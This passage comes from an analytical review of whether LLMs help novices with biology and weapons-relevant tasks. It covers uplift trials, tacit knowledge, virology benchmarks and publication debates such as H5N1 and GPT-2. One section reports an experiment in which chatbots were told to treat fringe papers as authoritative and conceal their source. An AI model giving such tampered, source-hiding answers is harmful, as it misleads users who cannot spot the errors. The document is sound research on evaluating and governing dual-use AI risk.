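An internet-only group is also becoming harder to create. Search engines now show LLM-written answers above their results, so experimenters have to block those answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial in a laboratory, also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read forums but not post on them. Outside a trial, many people who get stuck would ask someone who knows, so a trial that prevents this may overstate how much an LLM adds.

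### Biology problems on a computer

The clearest gains are in work that people can do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of biology experiments on eight sets of problems. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the short questions that made up six of the sets, using LLMs for some tasks and only the internet for others. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long task each, either with LLMs or without. The LLM users could choose among several models from 2025 and compare the models' answers.

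Access to LLMs raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio, and the accuracy ratio is about 3.5. The *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* review repeats the mistake. The gain is large by either measure, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is entirely above 1. But the short-answer results depend on the same ten people, and participants with LLMs still got more than four in five answers wrong.

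The gains varied widely between tasks. On one programming task the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78, while on another both groups scored zero. On the longest problem, which took up to 13 hours and which only 15 people attempted, the internet-only group scored 0.58 and the LLM group 0.53, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the paper the problem came from, and they suspect that this removed the part of the work where LLMs would have helped most. If they are right, LLMs help with such a problem mainly by making it easier to find the relevant research.

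Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with LLMs outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. On a virology troubleshooting test, the novices scored 27.7 percent and the experts 22.2 percent. On a test about handling human pathogens, the novices scored 41.3 percent and the experts 31.0 percent. The experts scored higher on general molecular biology, with 32.5 percent against the novices' 25.3 percent.

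The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no LLM, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Time alone doesn't explain the scores of the novices who used an LLM, because those with only the internet had the same amount of time and scored 5.1 percent on the virology test. But experts could probably have made better use of an extra hour, so the comparison is not evidence that the novices had reached an expert's level of understanding.

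The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2 percent, nearly twice the score of the novices using LLMs. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the best model scored 60.5 percent and the assisted novices 42.2 percent. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where assisted novices outscored every model. That result is weak evidence, because a few participants found questions from this exam posted in full online, and Zhang and colleagues cut that part of the study short.

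People who do worse than the tool they are using must be asking it the wrong things or rejecting its right answers. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. They also used software to classify the participants' written comments, and found that LLM access made major corrections more common but did not detectably change how often people worked out an explanation for themselves. The novices applied knowledge that many of them had not absorbed.

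Participants with LLMs also had trouble telling which answers to trust. When they said they were 100 percent confident, they were right about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for the internet-only group. LLMs therefore reduced overconfidence somewhat, but most of it remained.

### Plans on paper

Planning a whole project is a broader test than answering questions. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans. Those written with the Claude 4 models, released in 2025, scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical mistakes than those written without Claude.

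A similar experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference. Anthropic attributes the contrast to two years of progress in the models. That is plausible, but RAND's experiment had only 15 teams, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

A much larger trial found a smaller benefit from the model than Anthropic did. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), tested an unreleased Amazon model on 527 people who had some relevant education but no completed degree in the field. One group wrote a plan with the model from the start, another used only ordinary search, and a third wrote a plan with search and revised it with the model on a second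 day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Gupta and colleagues called the uplift "material" only if a measure improved in both comparisons by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale. Only the radiological plans met that standard. The biological plans showed the least uplift of the four. Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model more widely, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it.

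Anthropic and Amazon tested different models and graded the plans differently, so it isn't possible to tell which difference explains their conflicting results in biology. Amazon's rule is also strict enough to reject a real but moderate improvement. Both companies tested their own products, and in both tests experts had to guess whether a plan would work because nobody could ethically try it.

The Amazon trial also shows why the quality of a model's answers is a poor measure of uplift. In the chemical part, experts rated the model's instruction at expert level or better in 69 percent of cases, yet the plans did not meet the standard for material uplift. People with a search engine had evidently done nearly as well on the measures that counted. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models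 could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria. That finding calls for the same caution, because it does not measure how much better people would do with the protocols than without them.

### In the laboratory

Laboratory trials take months to organize, and the early ones were tiny. In 2024 Anthropic gave eight people some basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no evidence that Claude helped, but both groups did surprisingly well. If nearly everyone can finish a task without an LLM, there is little room for an LLM to help.

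In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it.

Chance could easily produce a difference this large. If the same four people would have finished with or without ChatGPT, dividing the ten at random would put at least three of the four in the ChatGPT group about 26 percent of the time. The results after a second attempt are unclear, because the paper gives the internet-only total as three of five, but its counts add up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed any gap between the groups.

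The most useful part of the Los Alamos study may be its account of how people used the tool. Romero-Severson and colleagues first tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with speech and video, but its instructions often mentioned a red button on machines that had none. The later, text-based version did not seem to have this problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Hong and colleagues ran a far larger trial from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist would produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to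 use.

An industry body that includes Anthropic helped fund the trial. To guard against bias, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome (completion of three core tasks) in advance and kept the people who judged the results unaware of who had used an LLM.

Many people expected the LLM group to do clearly better. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records to predict the trial's results. The forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group (about 9 people) and 27 percent of the LLM group (about 21) would complete the core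 tasks.

Five people in the internet group (6.6 percent) and four in the LLM group (5.2 percent) did. The *P* value was 0.759, which means that if LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the LLM group about three times in four. It does not mean that there is a 76 percent probability that LLMs don't help.

So few people succeeded that two more finishing in the LLM group would have put it ahead of the internet group. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6 percent, the LLM group's could be anywhere from about 2 to 17 percent. The trial is therefore good evidence against the 27 percent that forecasters predicted, but weak evidence about anything smaller. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success almost two times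 in three.

### Where the LLM group did better

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that an LLM multiplies a novice's chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, there is an 85.5 percent probability that LLMs help at all, and they are unlikely to multiply the chance of success by more than 2.62.

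The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered. Its estimate of 1.42 also applies to a single hypothetical task. For completing the actual sequence of three core tasks, the statistical model's estimate is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, whereas cubing 1.42 would give almost 3.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In growing human cells, one of the core tasks, 53 people in the LLM group succeeded, compared with 42 in the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the LLM group than of the internet group completed the step. People with LLMs got started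 more often and got further, but both groups mostly failed to finish.

Bad advice was one reason. On a DNA assembly task, LLM users requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Between weeks two and eight, LLM users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them.

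Participants who used the models more did no better on the cell task. Two in five never uploaded a photograph of their work, though the models could have examined one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because some bench skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

### Newer models

All the laboratory trials above used models from 2025 or earlier. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues re-examined the chat transcripts from the Hong trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), a study for RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. They found that the LLMs had frequently given incorrect advice and that models from 2026 advise more accurately. They conclude that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding the novices back.

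The trial probably understates what a beginner could do with a current model, but by how much is unclear. More accurate advice would help most where a wrong answer ruined the work, and least where people had the right instructions but could not carry them out. The Zhang results are another reason for caution, since people used only part of what the models could do even in tasks without laboratory work.

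Trials with 2026 models have begun outside biology. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that gives an AI model additional training, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had an LLM, so this is the gain from a newer model rather than uplift over a search engine. It suggests that results from one generation of models can go out of date quickly, at least for programming.

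Developers have also built more realistic tests of the models themselves. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, uses 100 routine laboratory problems to test whether AI agents can interpret raw experimental data. Such tests can show whether a model is likely to give good advice, but the Hong trial gives reason not to use them to predict people's performance.

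### Whether beginners are the right people to test

Critics of the novice trials argue that they study the wrong people. Someone with no training may be unable to finish a hard project however much advice they get, while someone with a year or two of laboratory experience may lack only what an LLM can supply. The same argument applies to the spread of harmless research knowledge, where the most likely user of a new method is a graduate student or a scientist from a neighboring field.

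Simple arithmetic gives the objection some force. Suppose that an LLM triples the odds of success for everyone, whatever their training.

| Success rate without an LLM | Success rate with an LLM | Extra successes per 100 people | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (beginners) | 14% | 9 | 2.7 |
| 40% (partly trained) | 67% | 27 | 1.7 |
| 95% (specialists) | 98% | 3 | 1.03 |

Beginners have the largest risk ratio, but the partly trained group gains three times as many successes as beginners do. Specialists gain little because they rarely fail. A study that reports only ratios would make beginners appear to benefit most.

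The table is based on the assumption that an LLM is equally useful to everyone, but it may help people with background knowledge more or less than others. Hong and colleagues suggest that these people ask more precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong, which would make the effect larger for them. Cohen and Levinthal's account of learning also suggests this. But these people already know some of what the LLM would tell them, which would make the effect smaller.

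Hong and colleagues used the cell task in their trial to test whether prior experience in biology changed the effect of having an LLM, and found no significant sign that it did. But they had admitted only people with almost no laboratory experience, so participants differed too little in experience for the test to settle the question.

One experiment that did compare novices with experts tested emergency response rather than research. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) found that LLM help raised participants' total score on a simulated rescue task. The estimated gain was larger for experts, but too uncertain to rule out their gaining the same as novices or less. For the number of victims found per step, the estimate favored novices but was just as uncertain. The eye-tracking results were clearer. Novices relied more heavily on the LLM for guidance, while experts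 divided their attention between its messages and the scene.

In a medical study closer to the cases the critics have in mind, a graduate student and a high-school student used LLMs to write programs that predict premature birth and a baby's gestational age from patient data. Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find* reports that their results matched those of expert teams that had analyzed the same data, and in one case beat them. SciTechDaily's *AI Chatbots Just Outperformed Human Teams in Analyzing Medical Data* reports that the students had working code within minutes and submitted their findings to a journal within a few months.

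The study is encouraging, but it did not measure uplift because it had no comparison group of students working without an LLM. Only four of the eight chatbots produced usable code, and the prompts were short but highly technical. Like the students who took up CRISPR early, these students were beginners with unusually good support, working with senior scientists who had helped run the original competition.

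There is still a case for testing complete beginners because there are so many of them. Even a small rise in their success rate could add more capable people than a large rise among graduate students. But a trial in which nine out of 153 people finish cannot detect a small rise. A trial that gave the same task to beginners, graduate students and specialists, with or without an LLM, would show who gains most. The graduate students' results would probably be the most informative, since more of them than beginners would probably succeed, but few would find the task easy.

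## How much of expertise can be put into words

Most people can recognize a friend in a crowd but couldn't describe the face well enough for a stranger to pick it out. Collins (2001), a sociologist who has studied physicists since the 1970s, credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists also rely on such tacit knowledge. A lack of it may explain why so few of the 153 novices in the laboratory trial finished, though bad advice may also have contributed.

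Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" formulated explicitly. The difference between "has not been" and "cannot be" matters a lot for LLMs. A model that learns from text might supply what most people leave unwritten, as long as a few people mention it somewhere. Knowledge that cannot be written down is a harder problem. Some projects also fail because nobody can keep a team working together for years, which has more to do with organization than with knowledge.

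### Copying a laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, which used carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work at much more than half an atmosphere. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could make another in a few days. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins traced how the technique reached Britain, where he found seven laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to.

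Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded in building the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned through visits, phone calls and staff who moved between them. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, he added that nobody succeeded with advice from a "middle man" who had not built the laser. An LLM is also a middle man in this sense.

Scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that the information in a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British scientists answered visitors' questions but often volunteered nothing more, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

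Other details were missing because the builders did not know which ones mattered. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and could not make them. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing the news that rough electrodes worked would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

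Some failures went unexplained. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up. A scientist who had developed one of the designs told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

Collins did not claim that building the laser from published sources was impossible. By the time he wrote, an unusually detailed article had appeared with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, which shows that people could write down far more than they had at first. Even so, an American laboratory using the article first phoned the authors to check the measurements, and after the call it switched the electrodes from aluminum to graphite.

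### Building weapons

The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs also underestimated the practical work. They expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had not foreseen.

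In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented". If design stopped and the last designers taught no successors, they argued, anyone who wanted the weapons again would partly have to reinvent them, even if documents about how to design them survived.

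The clearest biological case comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes how the Soviet Union developed an anthrax weapon at a Russian institute and sent it to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The staff there had extensive protocols and samples, but production took five years. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions took three more years of tests, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

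Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that much tacit knowledge belongs to groups. A team that has worked together for years can do things that no single member fully understands, and this ability tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organization's habits and management can also help or hinder learning. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists physicists, fissile material, and institutions that can manage a large construction project among the prerequisites for a nuclear weapon.

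Secrecy makes expertise harder to develop and share. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as cases that suggest the threat of an inspection or police activity alone can make a program stop work, move its equipment and even destroy its documents. Covert groups also tend to divide their work in ways that keep members from learning from each other.

### What a language model could supply

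LLMs have the best chance with knowledge that people could write down but mostly haven't. Practical tips are scattered across theses, forum posts and the details of methods sections, and a model can bring them together for someone who would never have found them all. It can also suggest checks that the user did not think to ask about, which Collins's cautious hosts avoided. But a model cannot gather a tip, such as the one about the banister rail, until someone mentions it in print or online.

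A photograph of a failed result can also help, because it may show something that the user didn't think worth describing. But it would not have helped with one of the lasers, which worked because of the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that does not show in a picture. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory recognized the importance of the inductance only because of his earlier experience.

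Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, give a reason to think that a program that learned from text might pick up knowledge people cannot write down. Programmers used to have to spell out every rule, but machine-learning systems find patterns in examples. A system can learn to recognize a face even though nobody can explain how. With enough labeled pictures, it might learn to recognize unhealthy cells in the same way.

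That would give the model the skill, but a user who gets its verdict on each photograph may be no better at judging the next one alone. It also wouldn't improve the user's manual skills. A description of how to handle fragile cells can save a beginner some failed attempts, but the beginner still has to practice.

If the model does the task itself, the user may need neither the explanation nor the skill. This already works for some computer tasks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to divide DNA sequences into shorter pieces that a laboratory could order and rejoin. Eleven of the 13 models solved all ten problems at least once in three attempts. Software checked the designs, so the test could not show whether the pieces would join in a laboratory.

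An LLM can draft schedules, keep records and remind people what they agreed to do, but it can't easily supply the ability to run a long project. No training text contains what a team knows only collectively, and better advice doesn't stop people from quitting or suppliers from delivering the wrong parts. An LLM could still make a project easier to run by replacing some specialists. If it replaces three, the project has three fewer people to recruit, trust and coordinate. The laboratory trials provide little evidence about how LLMs affect long team projects, because they lasted eight weeks at most and tested individuals.

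### How customer-support agents learned from their best colleagues

The best causal evidence that AI can pass on unwritten practice comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,179 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for an American software company. Top agents tend to ask more questions before making a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but saves them from solving the wrong problem. Managers coached weaker agents once a week but had time to discuss only a few of their conversations.

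The company introduced an assistant based on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The assistant's developer had trained it further on past conversations, labeled by whether the agent solved the problem, how long it took and whether the agent was a top performer. The assistant suggested replies and linked to internal technical documents. Agents could ignore it, and on average they followed 38 percent of its suggestions.

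Agents got access at different times, mostly between November 2020 and February 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore use difference-in-differences, as in the Bing study, to compare agents who had the tool with those who did not have it yet. The company assigned chats at random, so agents could not pick the easy ones.

With the tool, agents solved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. The gain was 34 percent for the least skilled fifth and 46 percent for agents with less than a month on the job. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour, and the quality of their work fell slightly. In the version published in 2025, the average gain is 15 percent, and the best agents work slightly faster but the quality of their work still falls slightly.

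These results fit the idea that the tool spread the top agents' habits. The weakest and strongest agents' messages also became more alike, with similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, and the weaker agents' messages changed more. But some of the gain may have come from the links to internal documents, and that part would reflect easier access to written knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their evidence on the mechanism suggestive.

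Occasional outages of the tool were a test of whether the agents had learned anything. Agents who had been using it for one month were hardly faster during an outage than they had been before they started. After three months, agents were faster even without it. The improvement appeared among those who had followed its suggestions closely, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, take this as a sign that the system helped agents learn and retain answers. That may be right, but the outage results measure only how long chats lasted, not whether agents solved the problems. The time savings were also larger during outages than when the tool was working, which is hard to believe unless the chats were different. Agents who follow advice closely may also learn faster anyway.

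How well AI helps may depend on the setting. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved agents' interactions with customers but did not help agents solve more customer problems, and that it disrupted the work of top performers.

Customer support may be close to ideal for this kind of learning. Agents work entirely in text, so the transcript of a good conversation contains the skill even if nobody has ever described it. The assistant also learned from a very large number of conversations, both successful and unsuccessful. Agents could send a suggested reply with one click and usually found out within the hour whether it worked. In laboratory research, by contrast, notebooks leave out how someone held the pipette, scientists seldom publish failed experiments in any detail, and a biologist has to carry out a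 suggestion by hand and may wait days for the result.

The assistant also gave no suggestion when it had too little training data for the situation. A general-purpose chatbot usually answers anyway, and its user has to decide whether to believe the answer.

### Questions about virology

The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, is meant to measure troubleshooting knowledge that people normally pick up in a laboratory. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one.

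Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on the 107 text-only questions in the July 2026 version. Virologists had scored 21.1 percent on these questions. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 percent, and Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52 percent. The comparison did not include closed models.

The scoring rule may make the difference in knowledge look larger than it is. Suppose a question has six statements and a person judges each one correctly 77 percent of the time, independently of the others. That person would get all six right about 21 percent of the time (0.77⁶), which is close to the experts' score. Someone who judges each statement correctly about 91 percent of the time would get all six right about 57 percent of the time (0.91⁶), which is close to the best model's score.

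A more basic limitation is that a question with an answer key can test only knowledge that someone has put into words. High scores are good evidence that LLMs have absorbed many tips that textbooks leave out, but no evidence about skills that experts can't explain. Reflection AI also left out the 172 questions that require images, so its scores don't show how well the models interpret a photograph of a failed experiment.

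Critics reply that answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it, and Collins is an example. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Collins, who is not a physicist, has twice passed an "imitation game", a version of the Turing test with human participants, after 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers. Being able to answer like a physicist would not qualify him to build a detector. Reflection AI likewise cautions that the virology test does not measure laboratory work or how much a model would help a person do it.

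### Knowing what not to read

Collins thinks that much of expertise comes from belonging to a group. According to Taber's (2013) review of one of his books, he places an important form of tacit knowledge in society rather than in individual heads. Collins and colleagues apply this to LLMs. They argue that professional physicists know which papers to ignore because they have spent years talking with other physicists face to face. An LLM has only the text that physicists and everyone else have written.

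To demonstrate the danger, Collins and colleagues gave two customized versions of ChatGPT ten papers each from viXra, a website for alternative scientific views. One set was about gravitational waves and the other about the fine-structure constant, a number important in atomic physics. They told the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to reveal their source. Selecting the papers took about ten hours per topic.

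Two physicists then graded the answers out of ten. On gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, while the customized version never scored more than 2. The bad answers were fluent and detailed, and the team members who were not physicists could not have told them from the good ones without help. Collins and colleagues call such deliberate tampering "malignment".

The experiment is convincing evidence about tampering but weak support for Collins and colleagues' account of expertise. The customized chatbot gave fringe answers because the researchers had told it to, and a physicist given the same instructions could have written something similar. The ordinary version had no face-to-face training either, yet it mostly agreed with the experts. Collins and colleagues say this is because mainstream science dominates online material on technical subjects. If so, written sources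 can convey much of what a scientific community accepts, at least in fields that people write about often.

A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to testing judgment. The researchers asked several LLMs to write a paper on a supposed discovery by LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory. The discovery was a black hole with 1,000 times the sun's mass circling a neutron star with ten times the sun's mass. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 suns, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None pointed out that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy black hole. Since the prompt asked for a paper and not a check, the models may have followed the request without using everything they had learned, though a graduate student in the field would probably have objected anyway.

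### The dispute over "de-skilling"

"De-skilling" is the claim that a technology lets people do work without the expertise it used to require. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that people have made this claim about biological weapons since the 1980s, first for technologies such as DNA synthesis and CRISPR and now for AI. She thinks the claim is wrong each time, for similar reasons.

She argues that AI-generated instructions, however detailed, are still only explicit information. This is true, but it doesn't settle how much practice a person needs after reading them. The staff at Stepnogorsk had protocols but had nobody beside them to ask until the visitors came. An LLM with the right knowledge might have done part of the visitors' job if they mostly answered questions, but it could not have if they mostly showed people what to do. Her account does not separate the two, and she argues that people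 often pass on skills without either side noticing.

She also argues that beginners cannot tell when an AI's advice is wrong. The trial with 153 novices supports this, but newer models give bad advice less often, so their users need less skill at spotting it.

Her objection to how analysts assess the threat is harder to answer with a better model. She says most assessments focus on whether AI could help someone design a dangerous agent and neglect the stages between the design and a weapon. Each stage requires different skills, and mistakes at one can ruin the work of the others. A high score on a virology test doesn't show whether a group could get through all of them. Her best-documented cases are state programs. These may have needed more than a small group would, but a small group would also start with fewer people and less experience.

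People who disagree about de-skilling often have different kinds of tacit knowledge in mind. Those who expect AI to remove the barrier tend to think of tips that fit in a sentence, like the one about the banister rail. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks of the knowledge held by the team at Stepnogorsk. Both kinds exist, and we can't tell from historical cases how much a given project depends on each.

She proposes that bodies such as the National Academies of Sciences work with scientists who use AI in their experiments, to learn what goes wrong and how the scientists fix it. Collins's laser study would be a good model for that research, which could follow one new technique as it spreads and record whether laboratories with an LLM still have to phone or visit someone who has made it work.

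## When publishing a finding does more harm than good

How much skill a new technique requires usually becomes clear only after other people have tried it. Its discoverers have to decide whether to publish without knowing this, and if the technique could be dangerous, they may not be able to reverse the decision. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem. It distinguishes several types of information hazard, and its definition covers true information that might spread as well as information that already has.

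A "data hazard" comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea, or even the news that something is possible, because a capable person can work out the specifics from there. An "attention hazard" comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Someone looking for an effective way to do harm has many options to sort through, and experts save them a lot of time by announcing which one worries them most.

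Removing the detailed method from a paper reduces the data hazard but not the idea hazard. It can also add an attention hazard, because people may infer that what was withheld is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Bostrom cataloged these risks but did not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. Later in 2011, a US committee had to weigh the two.

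### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 about 60 percent of those with a confirmed infection had died. It did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it ever could. That year, two groups made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted its own to *Nature*.

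The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review both papers. According to official statements collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general result but omit the methods and mutations needed to repeat the experiments. Its members wanted governments to know that H5N1 could evolve into a pandemic virus, so that governments could prepare. In Bostrom's terms, they accepted the idea hazard and tried to remove the data hazard. The recommendation was not binding, but the members called it unprecedented in the life sciences.

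Ingham and Hautefeuille (2011) reported in *Scientists fight back in 'mutant flu' research row* that leading virologists had warned of censorship. Fouchier's group disagreed with the recommendation but sent *Science* a revised version, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. In National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?*, the virologist Vincent Racaniello argued that Fouchier's finding enabled only more experiments. The best follow-up work, he added, often comes from unknown scientists who take a fresh look at a problem, and no list of approved readers would include them.

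In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to suspend this kind of work for 60 days, and the journals held the papers back. The World Health Organization then brought 22 people to Geneva, including some who had worked on the studies and some from countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and shortened versions of the papers and concluded that publishing the shortened ones was not workable.

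Some participants pointed out that both groups had used well-known methods, so knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what the journals had removed. There was also no system for sharing the details only with health officials and laboratories around the world, and nobody could build one quickly. The participants preferred full publication, but only after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

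At the end of March the NSABB met again to consider revised versions of both papers. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority now thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that both caused severe disease and spread through the air between ferrets. They had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health agencies monitor wild viruses, and they worried that secrecy would damage international cooperation.

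The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper did describe such a virus and would soon help someone misuse the research. They also doubted that surveillance would benefit much, because existing systems could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread. The US government sided with the majority in April, and both papers later appeared.

The board favored openness in this case, but did not decide that scientists should always publish. The majority that supported publication still said that *Science* should leave out any further details that would let someone build a virus with both properties, and the whole board wanted a system for sharing sensitive findings with selected people. Its members disagreed mainly about what a reader could do with Fouchier's paper and how soon.

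The board's general rule was to support unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or no benefit could justify the danger. How soon that risk arises depends partly on how much help readers can get, which the board could treat as roughly fixed in 2012.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI faced a similar decision in February 2019 over GPT-2, an early LLM with 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced the model and said OpenAI would not release the full version, because the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights.

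OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many organizations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted what it called "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time, watching how people used each, and meanwhile sharing the biggest with selected research partners. It released four sizes over nine months.

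By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University did so publicly, releasing a full-sized version before OpenAI did. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no experience with language models and needed about $50,000 worth of rented computing. They argued that many others could do the same and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

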